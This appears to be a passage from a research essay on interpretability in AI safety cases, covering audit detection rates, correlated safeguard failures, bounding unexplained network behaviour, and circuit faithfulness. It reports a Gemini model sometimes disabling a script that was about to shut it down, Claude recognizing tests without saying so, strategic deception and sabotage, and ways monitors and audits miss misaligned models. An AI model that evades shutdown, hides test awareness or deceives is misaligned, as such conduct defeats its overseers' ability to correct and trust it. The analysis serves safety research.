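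When an audit flags a suspicious mechanism, researchers can also intervene on it and check whether the behavior changes as they predicted. Suppose that such checks cut false alarms from 5% to 1% and lose none of the real cases. A flag that survives them raises the probability of misalignment to about 87%. A clean result gives researchers no particular mechanism to investigate, so they can only search more of the network or search it better. For a clean result to lower the probability from 10% to 0.1%, the audit would have to catch about 99.1% of misaligned models. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda wrote that he would be shocked if probes, simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs in new generations of models.

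Even a confirmed flag can have an innocent cause. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, imagines a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model may be malicious or merely confused, and he thinks developers will not get a proper response unless they can show which. His team had seen a milder case with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. Without needing to examine the model's internals, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its math problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

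### Measuring the detection rate

The example depends on the detection rate, which a developer cannot work out from the share of the network that an explanation covers. A small part may contain most of the signs of misalignment, or none. The rate has to come from trials on models already known to be misaligned. Researchers usually make these models by training a flaw into them, then ask auditors who do not know about the flaw to find it.

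However, a rate measured on such models may not apply to the model a developer wants to release. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such reasoning and fail on a model that deceives strategically. They also consider deliberately flawed models so artificial that studies of them may pick up quirks that do not generalize.

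A developer who is unsure which detection rate applies should average over the possibilities. Suppose a misaligned model is equally likely to be the kind the audit catches 60% of the time or the kind it catches 10% of the time. The average detection rate is 35%, and a clean result leaves about a 7.1% probability of misalignment. Among 1,000 models, 20 of the kind that is easier to catch and 45 of the harder kind would pass, so about 69% of the remaining risk comes from the harder kind. Running the same audit again would therefore help less than it did the first time.

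### Safeguards that fail together

The remaining risk is a reason to add a different kind of test. Suppose a behavioral test has the same error rates as the original audit, catching 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. If the two methods make their errors independently, only 16 of the 100 misaligned models pass both, and two clean results lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 1.9%. If both methods err on the same models, the second clean result adds nothing and the probability stays at about 4.5%. Multiplying the two miss rates is valid only if the errors are independent, so a developer needs to know how often the second method misses a model that the first has already missed.

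A method that catches fewer misaligned models overall can be worth more if it catches more of those that earlier tests missed. For example, a behavioral test might leave 40 misaligned models undetected. A second, similar test might catch 60% of misaligned models overall but only 10% of these, or four, because they passed the first test for reasons that also help them pass the second. An audit of the internals that catches only 30% of misaligned models, but does so regardless of how they behave in tests, would find twelve.

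Nanda values interpretability partly as a source of evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioral tests, and there is some reason to expect this difference. A reader who commented on his post suggested that companies put great effort into training what their models say, so a model could learn to sound friendly without its internals changing to match. Behavioral tests also fail when models recognize them, and a model's internal activity can reveal that recognition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to look for such recognition before it released Claude Opus 4.6. One language model translates a piece of internal activity into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activity from that text. The translations revealed cases in which Claude had recognized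 that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

The errors would overlap in other circumstances. A probe trained on misbehavior that behavioral tests have already caught may miss the same kinds of cases as the tests. If a developer trains a model until neither the tests nor the probe raises an alarm, the model may have learned to pass both. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Nanda warned against assuming that methods that use a model's internals are safer or more robust than those that don't. He said experiments should show any such advantage, for instance that these methods hold up better on a different set of inputs.

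### Has the research paid off?

In a May 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that mechanistic research belongs among the safeguards, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, but its output barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values. Other researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when they tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind a single task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

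Hendrycks and Hiscott think these failures have a common cause, which is that neural networks are too complex to understand from their smallest parts up. They compare this to meteorology, where forecasters do not predict the weather by following every molecule. Any explanation short enough for people to use will leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are. They prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and to strengthen or weaken those patterns directly.

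The DeepMind team concedes much of this record, and Orgad and colleagues, who work on interpretability, acknowledge that people often see the field as lacking practical impact. But the Sonnet 4.5 result came from adjusting a pattern of activity across many neurons, which is very close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Their objection to explanations built up from neurons and circuits doesn't apply to other partial knowledge of a model's internals. Anthropic's audits have also used internal evidence, so "roughly nonexistent" is now too harsh, at least for interpretability in the broad sense.

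Their criticism does expose a weakness in the incremental view as a claim about mechanistic explanations. Researchers can use a steering vector to change how a model behaves without learning much about how the model works. Nanda, Engels and colleagues admit that their new program is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they advise researchers to try simple methods before complicated ones. Success with a steering vector is evidence that access to a model's internals is useful, but it is weaker evidence that a partly explained circuit would be useful.

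Other critics think the new program aims too low. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the safety field no longer tries for the deep understanding that could solve misalignment. Nanda replied that he does not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but that modest methods could still reduce the risk a great deal. They disagree mainly about which research deserves more effort, and a developer deciding whether to release a model can use the modest methods whoever is right.

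### When an explanation is too convincing

The calculation assumes that developers know how good their evidence is, and a plausible explanation can make this hard to judge. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported that parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its main methods, including sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

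An explanation that would look just as good for a random network should not change anyone's mind about a trained one. But people may find it persuasive anyway, and this can leave them worse off than if they had done no audit. Suppose a company releases any model it considers less than 1% likely to be misaligned. It starts at 10% for a new model and believes its audit catches 95% of misaligned models, so a clean result seems to lower the probability to about 0.6%. If the audit really catches only 10%, the probability is still above 9%, and the company releases a model it would have held back without the audit.

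Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which means testing it against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. The DeepMind team wants findings to pass tests that do not depend on interpretability concepts. It considers "this feature seems to represent awareness of being tested" worse evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often". These precautions would reduce overconfidence, but a developer who followed them still would not know how many misaligned models an audit misses. Behavioral tests can mislead people in the same way, as the 0% result for Sonnet 4.5 did, so the danger of overconfidence is a reason to measure the error rates of both behavioral tests and explanations.

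### The comparison with medicine

Defenders of partial explanations could point to medicine, where regulators approve drugs without a complete account of how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Partial knowledge can also make drugs safer. The allergy drug terfenadine could cause dangerous heart rhythms, and researchers found that it did so by blocking a channel in heart cells. Drug developers now routinely check whether new compounds block the same channel, even if they know little about their other effects.

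But regulators can accept gaps in what is known about how a drug works because they have clinical trials, which are behavioral tests. A drug can't recognize a trial and act differently during it, and later patients have bodies much like those of the trial participants. Developers turn to interpretability partly because tests of AI models lack these advantages, so they may have to rely more on a partial explanation of a model than regulators do on a partial explanation of a drug. Drugs also tend to harm patients one at a time, which gives regulators a chance to notice a pattern and withdraw the drug. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so someone who discovers an input that triggers a hidden flaw can use it against all the copies at once.

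## The case that a bounded remainder is enough

The bounding view holds that when a developer cannot explain part of a neural network, a safety claim needs only a limit on how often that part causes harm. The developer may be able to show that it does so on at most, say, one in a million inputs without knowing how it works. A fuse similarly limits the harm from unknown electrical faults, because it cuts the power when the current gets too high, whatever the reason.

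People who hold this position agree with the completeness view that the unexplained part may contain any mechanism. Their position requires more than the incremental view does, because someone has to quantify the harm that part could cause. It suits claims about rates better than claims of absence, since even a very low limit on harm is compatible with a mechanism that rarely acts.

### From the parts to the whole

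Suppose that an explanation divides the inputs a network will receive into an explained region, where the explanation accounts for what the network does, and a remainder. Every input falls in one or the other, so

total harm rate = (share explained × harm rate there) + (share unexplained × harm rate there).

If the developer knows the two shares, an upper limit on each harm rate gives an upper limit on the total.

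In the door network, the remainder is the eight inputs with code 7291, which activate unit 3 and make up 0.01% of the total. The door opens wrongly on seven of them, so the formula gives

(0.9999 × 0) + (0.0001 × 0.875) = 0.0000875,

or 7 in 80,000, as before. A tester who picked inputs at random would need about 11,400 tries on average to see a wrong opening. A tester who tried only inputs that activate unit 3 would have a seven in eight chance of seeing one on the first try. To take this shortcut, the researcher has to know that unit 3 can override the other units, but does not have to know what it responds to.

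### What testing can show by itself

The developer also needs a limit on the harm rate in the remainder, and the obvious way to get one is to test it. If a network does harm on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* random tests are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier figure of three million clean tests for a limit of one in a million comes from this rule.

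Engineers faced the consequences of this rule long before modern AI. Civil aviation commonly requires that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed once. With 10,000 copies running together, the average wait would still be 114 years. They allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception does not apply to flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

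Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, they would have to watch it for a billion hours. After a short test, only someone who was already nearly convinced could reasonably be confident of such a low failure rate. Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

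The extra confidence would therefore have to come from something other than tests. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a developer's record on similar products, backup programs written by separate teams, and mathematical proof all help, but not enough for the strictest requirements. A mechanistic explanation is another possible source of confidence, and the bounding view depends on it being a good one.

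Language models are much easier to test than aircraft, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and three million tests are often affordable. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had already made very long tests feasible for conventional software. They expected other doubts to become more important, such as whether testers can trust the procedure that decides if an answer is correct. For a chatbot, that procedure is usually a person or another model judging whether a reply is harmful. A judge who never recognizes a certain kind of harm will report none, however many tests are run. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that it had set a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and new kinds of evidence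 can move it.

### A thousand times fewer tests

Suppose an explanation shows that a network is harmless throughout a region that covers 99.9% of its inputs. The developer then runs 3,000 random tests on the other 0.1% and finds no harm, which limits the harm rate there to about one in a thousand. The total is at most

(0.999 × 0) + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Without the explanation, the same limit would have taken three million clean tests. The number of tests falls in proportion to the share of inputs left unexplained, so an explanation with modest coverage saves much less:

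| Share of inputs explained | Clean tests for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000,000 |
| 50% | 1,500,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |

The developer still has to find 3,000 inputs that belong to the remainder. If the only way to find them is to draw ordinary inputs and keep the unexplained ones, the developer will have to sort through about three million. The explanation saves effort only if sorting an input takes less work than running the network on it and judging the answer. If the developer has to run the network anyway to see which parts become active, the explanation saves only the work of judging, which can still be a large saving when the judges are people.

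### What the calculation assumes

The zero in the formula assumes that the explained region is harmless, which is the hardest thing to establish. If the harm rate there were one in 100,000, the total would be about 11 in a million. None of the 3,000 tests would reveal this, because all of them were on the remainder. The developer could test the explained region too, but showing that its harm rate is below one in a million would take another three million tests, which would cancel the reduction in testing. The evidence has to come from the explanation, through reasoning that, like a proof, applies to every input in the region.

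Someone must also be able to tell which inputs the explanation covers, but explanations rarely specify them. They usually name parts of a network, while the formula requires a set of inputs. A researcher could treat an input as explained whenever the omitted parts contribute too little to change the outcome. In the door network, that means checking whether unit 3 is active. In a large language model, the omitted parts probably contribute something important to most outputs, so the explained region might be very small or empty. The common scores do not identify the explained inputs either. A circuit that accounts for 80% of the variance in a model's behavior does not necessarily explain 80% of its inputs, because it may be slightly wrong about all of them.

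The 0.1% share also has to be right. Suppose the developer checks 100,000 logged inputs and finds that 100 fall in the remainder. With 95% confidence, the true share could be as high as about 0.12%, which raises the total limit to about 1.2 in a million. The developer's overall confidence also falls, because two limits that each have a 5% chance of being wrong guarantee only 90% confidence that both are right.

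Finally, the formula assumes that the inputs keep arriving in the same proportions. If a new group of users sends 1% of its requests from the remainder instead of 0.1%, the limit rises to one in 100,000. If every input comes from the remainder, the explained region no longer matters:

(0 × 0) + (1 × 0.001) = 0.001.

The limit is then back to one in a thousand, the same as 3,000 tests would have shown without any explanation. A determined attacker can exceed even that limit by finding one harmful input and sending it every time. Bounding the remainder therefore protects well against accidents but much less against people who search for failures, unless the developer can show that even the worst input in the remainder does little harm.

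### A component that may never fail

Testing the remainder can limit its harm, and so can adding a simpler safeguard. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The main one depends on about 100,000 lines of software, and its designers had to show that it would fail in at most one emergency in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and does much less.

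Multiplying the failure rates of two such systems is as risky as multiplying the miss rates of two audits, because a difficult emergency may cause both to fail. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying is valid. It applies when the backup is simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Whether it has such a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so once an assessor has settled on a probability for that fact, learning that the main system has failed in a particular emergency gives no reason to change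 it. If the main system fails in a fraction *p*_A of emergencies and the backup has a probability *p*_B of being imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most *p*_A × *p*_B. This limit holds even if an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes that could defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what safety requires. With *p*_A at one in 1,000, *p*_B at one in 100 and *C* at one in 100,000, the limit is

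*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B ≈ 0.00002,

or two in 100,000. Improving both systems to one in 10,000 would make the product tiny, but *C* would keep the total just above one in 100,000. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, later studied a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", which is probably closer to what anyone could claim for a component taken from a neural network.

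An explained component can act as the backup only if it can prevent harm whatever the rest of the network does. Units 1 and 2 of the door network cannot, because unit 3 overrides them. But the company could write the rule "authorized and no lockdown" as a separate program and open the door only when the program and the network agree. Unit 3 could then no longer open the door against the rule, and nobody would need to explain that unit. Similarly, if a language model operates a company's payments, a short program could block any transfer above a fixed amount. This may be the most convincing form of the bounding view, although interpretability contributes little in this example, since an engineer could write the program without looking inside the model.

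A claim of perfection also covers every input, whereas an interchange accuracy of 99.991% suggests only that a component is reliable. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a single failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, and engineers must then replace the whole component. They suggest making the component very simple and checking it with formal proof.

Even a perfect monitor helps only if the property it checks corresponds closely to the harm. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor treated the roll data as faulty. As its designers had specified, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitored property can only be a more or less reliable match for the real event, because the match is closer in some cases than in others.

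This is a serious limitation for safeguards that watch a model's internal activity. A researcher may find a feature that usually becomes active when a model deceives someone, but this shows only how reliable the feature is by itself. The developer still has to measure how often it fails together with the other safeguards. Such a monitor also depends on the network it is supposed to check. If further training changes how the network represents deception, the network's behavior and the monitor could go wrong together, and that joint failure belongs in *C*.

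### Using only the explained inputs

A developer who can tell which inputs the explanation covers could refuse all the others. Aviation regulators have considered a similar approach. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network that spots other aircraft. They write that no performance guarantee on unseen data can hold unless the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, so their system needs a monitor that checks this while it runs. The monitor checks for inputs the developers planned for, which may differ from the inputs anyone can explain, but a developer could similarly check whether an explanation covers each input.

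If the check were perfect, the remainder could do no harm, and attackers would gain nothing by choosing inputs from it. Suppose instead that the check misses one in a hundred unexplained inputs and that, in the worst case, every missed input causes harm. In ordinary use the harm rate would be at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is ten times the limit from testing the remainder, but it requires no such tests. An attacker could still look for inputs that get past the check, so the developer would need to defend the check too.

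Refusing requests makes the system less useful. A model that receives a billion requests a day and refuses 0.1% of them turns away a million. These will often be unusual requests, for which people may most want a capable model. The developer could pass them to a person or a simpler model, but both make mistakes too, and the total harm rate has to include those mistakes. Refusing can also be dangerous, as it was when the Airbus displays went blank, and a system that controls something in motion may have no safe way to stop.

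The chance of an interruption grows quickly with the length of a task. If each step has a 0.1% chance of falling in the remainder, independently of the others, a task of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of finishing without an interruption. To finish 99% of such tasks without one, the developer would need an explanation that covers about 99.999% of steps. Restricted use therefore suits narrow systems with short tasks, such as the aircraft detector, much better than the general-purpose agents that raise the greatest safety concerns.

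### Recording what remains in doubt

A critic can question each assumption behind a limit, and a safety case should record those questions along with its evidence. In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to think that a claim may be false or that its evidence may not support it. A careful safety case lists the defeaters next to the claims they threaten and marks which ones the developer has answered.

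In the example of the million inputs, the claim that only 0.1% of inputs are unexplained might come from last month's traffic. One defeater is that users may behave differently after the next release. The developer could answer it by measuring the unexplained share every day and withdrawing the model if it goes above 0.2%, which would keep the limit near two in a million. Another defeater is that the judge may have failed to recognize some kind of harm during the tests. More tests with the same judge would not answer it. The developer could use a different judge or plant harmful replies to see whether the judge notices them, but some doubt will probably remain.

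A small doubt about the judge can add more risk than the original calculation allowed for. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judge is unreliable, and that in this case every input in the remainder does harm. That adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. Assuming that every input does harm is deliberately pessimistic, but the developer needs evidence about the judge to justify a better assumption. Littlewood and Rushby report that British nuclear assessors allow for such doubts by capping the claims they will accept. The recommended cap for causes shared by several safety systems is one in 100,000, however strong the argument for a lower figure seems.

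### Interpretability in published safety cases

AI developers began to plan safety cases for their most capable models before anyone had written a complete one. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose safety policies included them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisors vouch for it. A mechanistic explanation would mostly support an argument from trustworthiness. The bounding view is closer to an argument from control, since both are meant to limit the harm from something that nobody fully trusts.

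In 2024 Roger Grosse published three sketches of safety cases on Anthropic's blog, for a future class of models that the company calls AI Safety Level 4, or ASL-4. They address the risk that a model with advanced strategic abilities might sabotage its developer's work. One sketch uses mechanistic interpretability, another uses control measures, and the third analyzes the incentives that training gives a model. Grosse did not think any of them fully succeeded.

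The interpretability sketch does not require a complete explanation of the model. Researchers would break down its internal activity into features and look for "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would then watch for these features while people used the model. If any became active more than a handful of times, Anthropic would go back to a weaker model.

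Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find such features. By design, they are almost never active in ordinary use, but the standard automated way to work out what a feature represents is to look at examples that activate it. His question is a good example of a defeater, and it affects the whole argument because the sketch in effect treats an input as safe when no feature of high concern is active. That is justified only if the list of such features is complete or nearly complete, since a harmful plan that uses an unlisted feature would go undetected. Testing the list on deliberately flawed models would help only if harmful plans that arise on their own use the same features.

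The first complete case came in October 2025, when Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its current models. The company said it had never prepared a full case before and knew of none from another leading developer. It judged the risk very low, but not entirely negligible. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work on Claude Opus 4 that drew on information from hundreds of people. The original plan relied on evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment (including evidence from interpretability) and the controls around it. This plan did not suit current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

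The finished report instead examined nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. This also breaks a large risk into parts, but the parts are ways for things to go wrong instead of sets of inputs. Its remainder is the pathways that nobody listed, and the overall conclusion depends on how well the nine represent them. One advantage is that an explanation has to support only a particular step in a particular pathway, and other evidence can cover the steps it cannot support.

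Anthropic has continued to use interpretability in its assessments since then, mainly to inspect models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the methods the company used on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on one of the model's middle layers. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Such features can help investigators explain a particular action, but they do not provide the quantities in the formula, such as the share of inputs that the explanation covers or the harm rate in the rest. Song and colleagues describe quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open research area that could reduce the need for large safety margins.

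## Do high faithfulness scores limit what the remainder can contain?

To limit the harm from the unexplained part of a network, a developer has to know how large that part is and what it can do. Researchers most often publish faithfulness scores as evidence on this, and many look reassuring. A high score might mean that little is missing, as defenders of partial explanations hope, but the completeness view predicts that even a very high score leaves room for something dangerous. Researchers have tested how informative these scores are, mostly on a few circuits in small language models.

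### A circuit that scored 87%

The best-known of these circuits is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to a few groups of attention heads. Some heads detect which name appears twice, others turn attention away from that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

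A language model gives every possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and about 3.10 when they ablated everything outside the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance on this measure.

The researchers had good reason to look beyond the name movers, because ablating all of them at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads took over their role. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads and suspected that the model had learned the redundancy from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the model.

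A faithfulness score can miss redundancy completely. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy matches the model perfectly, but if someone deletes that copy from both, the circuit fails and the model carries on. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a test of completeness. For a set *K* of heads in the circuit *C*, they calculated

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|,

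where *M* is the full model and *F* is the average logit difference. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the result should be small for every choice of *K*.

There were too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small results, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But when the researchers searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, the result reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model could evidently do much of the task in ways that the circuit did not include.

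The researchers also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the fuller circuit's average differed by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the fuller circuit, even though the researchers already knew that the simpler one omitted working parts.

The explanation still helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they expected the model to make more errors when both names appeared twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The results are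 good evidence that the model uses repeated names, but they don't show what else it can do.

### Different tests give different scores

The 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several reasonable ways. The original study ablated whole heads by replacing their activity with averages, and only at certain positions in the sentence. Ablating individual connections instead of heads raised the score considerably. Using activity from another sentence instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating at every position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0% and others above 100%.

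The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that on one prompt the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, and on another the model's is 1 and the circuit's is 2. If we average first, both have a mean of 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

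In the invented example, the circuit also matches the model on average but is wrong on both prompts, because its errors cancel. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in the real data, where scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the calculation divides by the model's own logit difference, which was close to zero. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case too.

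No choice of ablation is correct for every purpose, because each one tests a slightly different task. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny network compiled from a known program, so its mechanism was already known. One connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero removed the information and broke the network. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changed nothing, because the activity was identical for both inputs. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under the first test but not the second.

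A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger is also the same on almost every input, because it is inactive. In the door network, unit 3 is 0 unless the department code is 7291. If a researcher replaces its value with one from another ordinary input, 0 replaces 0 and nothing changes. This is the kind of mechanism that is most important to rule out in a safety case, but the popular methods that use averages or other inputs can detect it only if the trigger appears among the test inputs.

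### Where published circuits do worst

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst. One was the indirect-object circuit. Another completes the description of a Python function, and the third completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

For each task, they paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 other sentences, for a million pairs. The other sentences supplied replacement activity for the ablated parts. They measured the difference between the circuit's predictions and the model's with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is almost certain of a word, a divergence of 5 means the circuit gives that word a probability below 1%.

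| Task | Average divergence | 99.9th percentile | Worst pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Python description | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |

The worst pair for the indirect-object circuit was ordinary. In the input, Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The model confidently predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the replacement sentence. The logit difference used by Wang and colleagues would miss much of this failure because it compares only two names. A circuit could score well by ranking "Tiffany" above "Sean" even if it gave a different word the highest probability.

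uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst inputs mentioned romantic objects. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. The ten worst pairs offer only modest support for this. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four involve a basketball. Still, a dormant part that wakes up in a particular context is exactly what an average over ordinary inputs would hide.

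The test was harsher than the original because the replacement sentences could mention different objects and places. With the original pairing, the average divergence fell, but the worst indirect-object pair was more than 15 standard deviations from the average. The circuit for later years did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The larger divergences arose when the first year was late in the century, as in 1694, so that few answers were possible, while the replacement sentence allowed nearly any answer.

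uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many random inputs a researcher needs for a reliable upper limit on a given percentile. A limit on the 99th percentile takes about 1,050 inputs for 95% confidence, and a limit on the 99.9th takes about 31,000 for 99.9% confidence. (These figures allow for a small margin in choosing the percentile.) Both are affordable, but a limit on the 99.9th percentile leaves the worst one in a thousand inputs unlimited. The disagreement on one input in a million, discussed earlier, would fit easily into that gap.

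### Better than chance, but incomplete

Published circuits can have gaps and still include parts of the network that matter for the task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) compared published circuits with random parts of the same networks. The indirect-object and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections.

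Shi and colleagues also set three strict standards for an ideal circuit:

- The circuit and the model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Once the circuit is ablated, how well the rest of the network does on an input should be unrelated to how well the intact model does.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

Two circuits in networks compiled from known programs met all three standards. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences met the last two, and the circuit for Python descriptions met only the last. The circuits for indirect objects and later years met none.

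The second standard is the most informative about the remainder. When a circuit fails it, the rest of the network still contains information about the task, so the explanation has left out something relevant. Failing the third standard is less worrying because it means the circuit is larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit without making it less faithful. A circuit can evidently include unnecessary connections and still omit relevant parts of the network.

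Passing either of the first two standards is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes if the test finds no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. Anyone who cites a pass as evidence that something is absent from the remainder would therefore need to state how large a problem the test could have detected.

### Inputs unlike the test set

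All of these tests used inputs from the task for which researchers had found the circuit. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between how well an explanation fits the data available when it was proposed and how well it does on new data. They count success on new data among the most important reasons to prefer one explanation to another. A safety claim usually depends on that success, because users will send inputs that no researcher collected.

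In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, where the task is to close each bracket with the right type. Then they simplified the internal values that determine which parts of the input the model attends to, a common first step in explaining attention. With these values reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model gave the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original model remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

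The simplified version usually made the model look less capable than it was. That error could be dangerous in a safety case, because a developer might conclude from the explanation that a model cannot do something harmful in unfamiliar conditions when it can. Sometimes the simplified version made the model look more capable than it was. When the researchers forced the model to attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, the altered version matched the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

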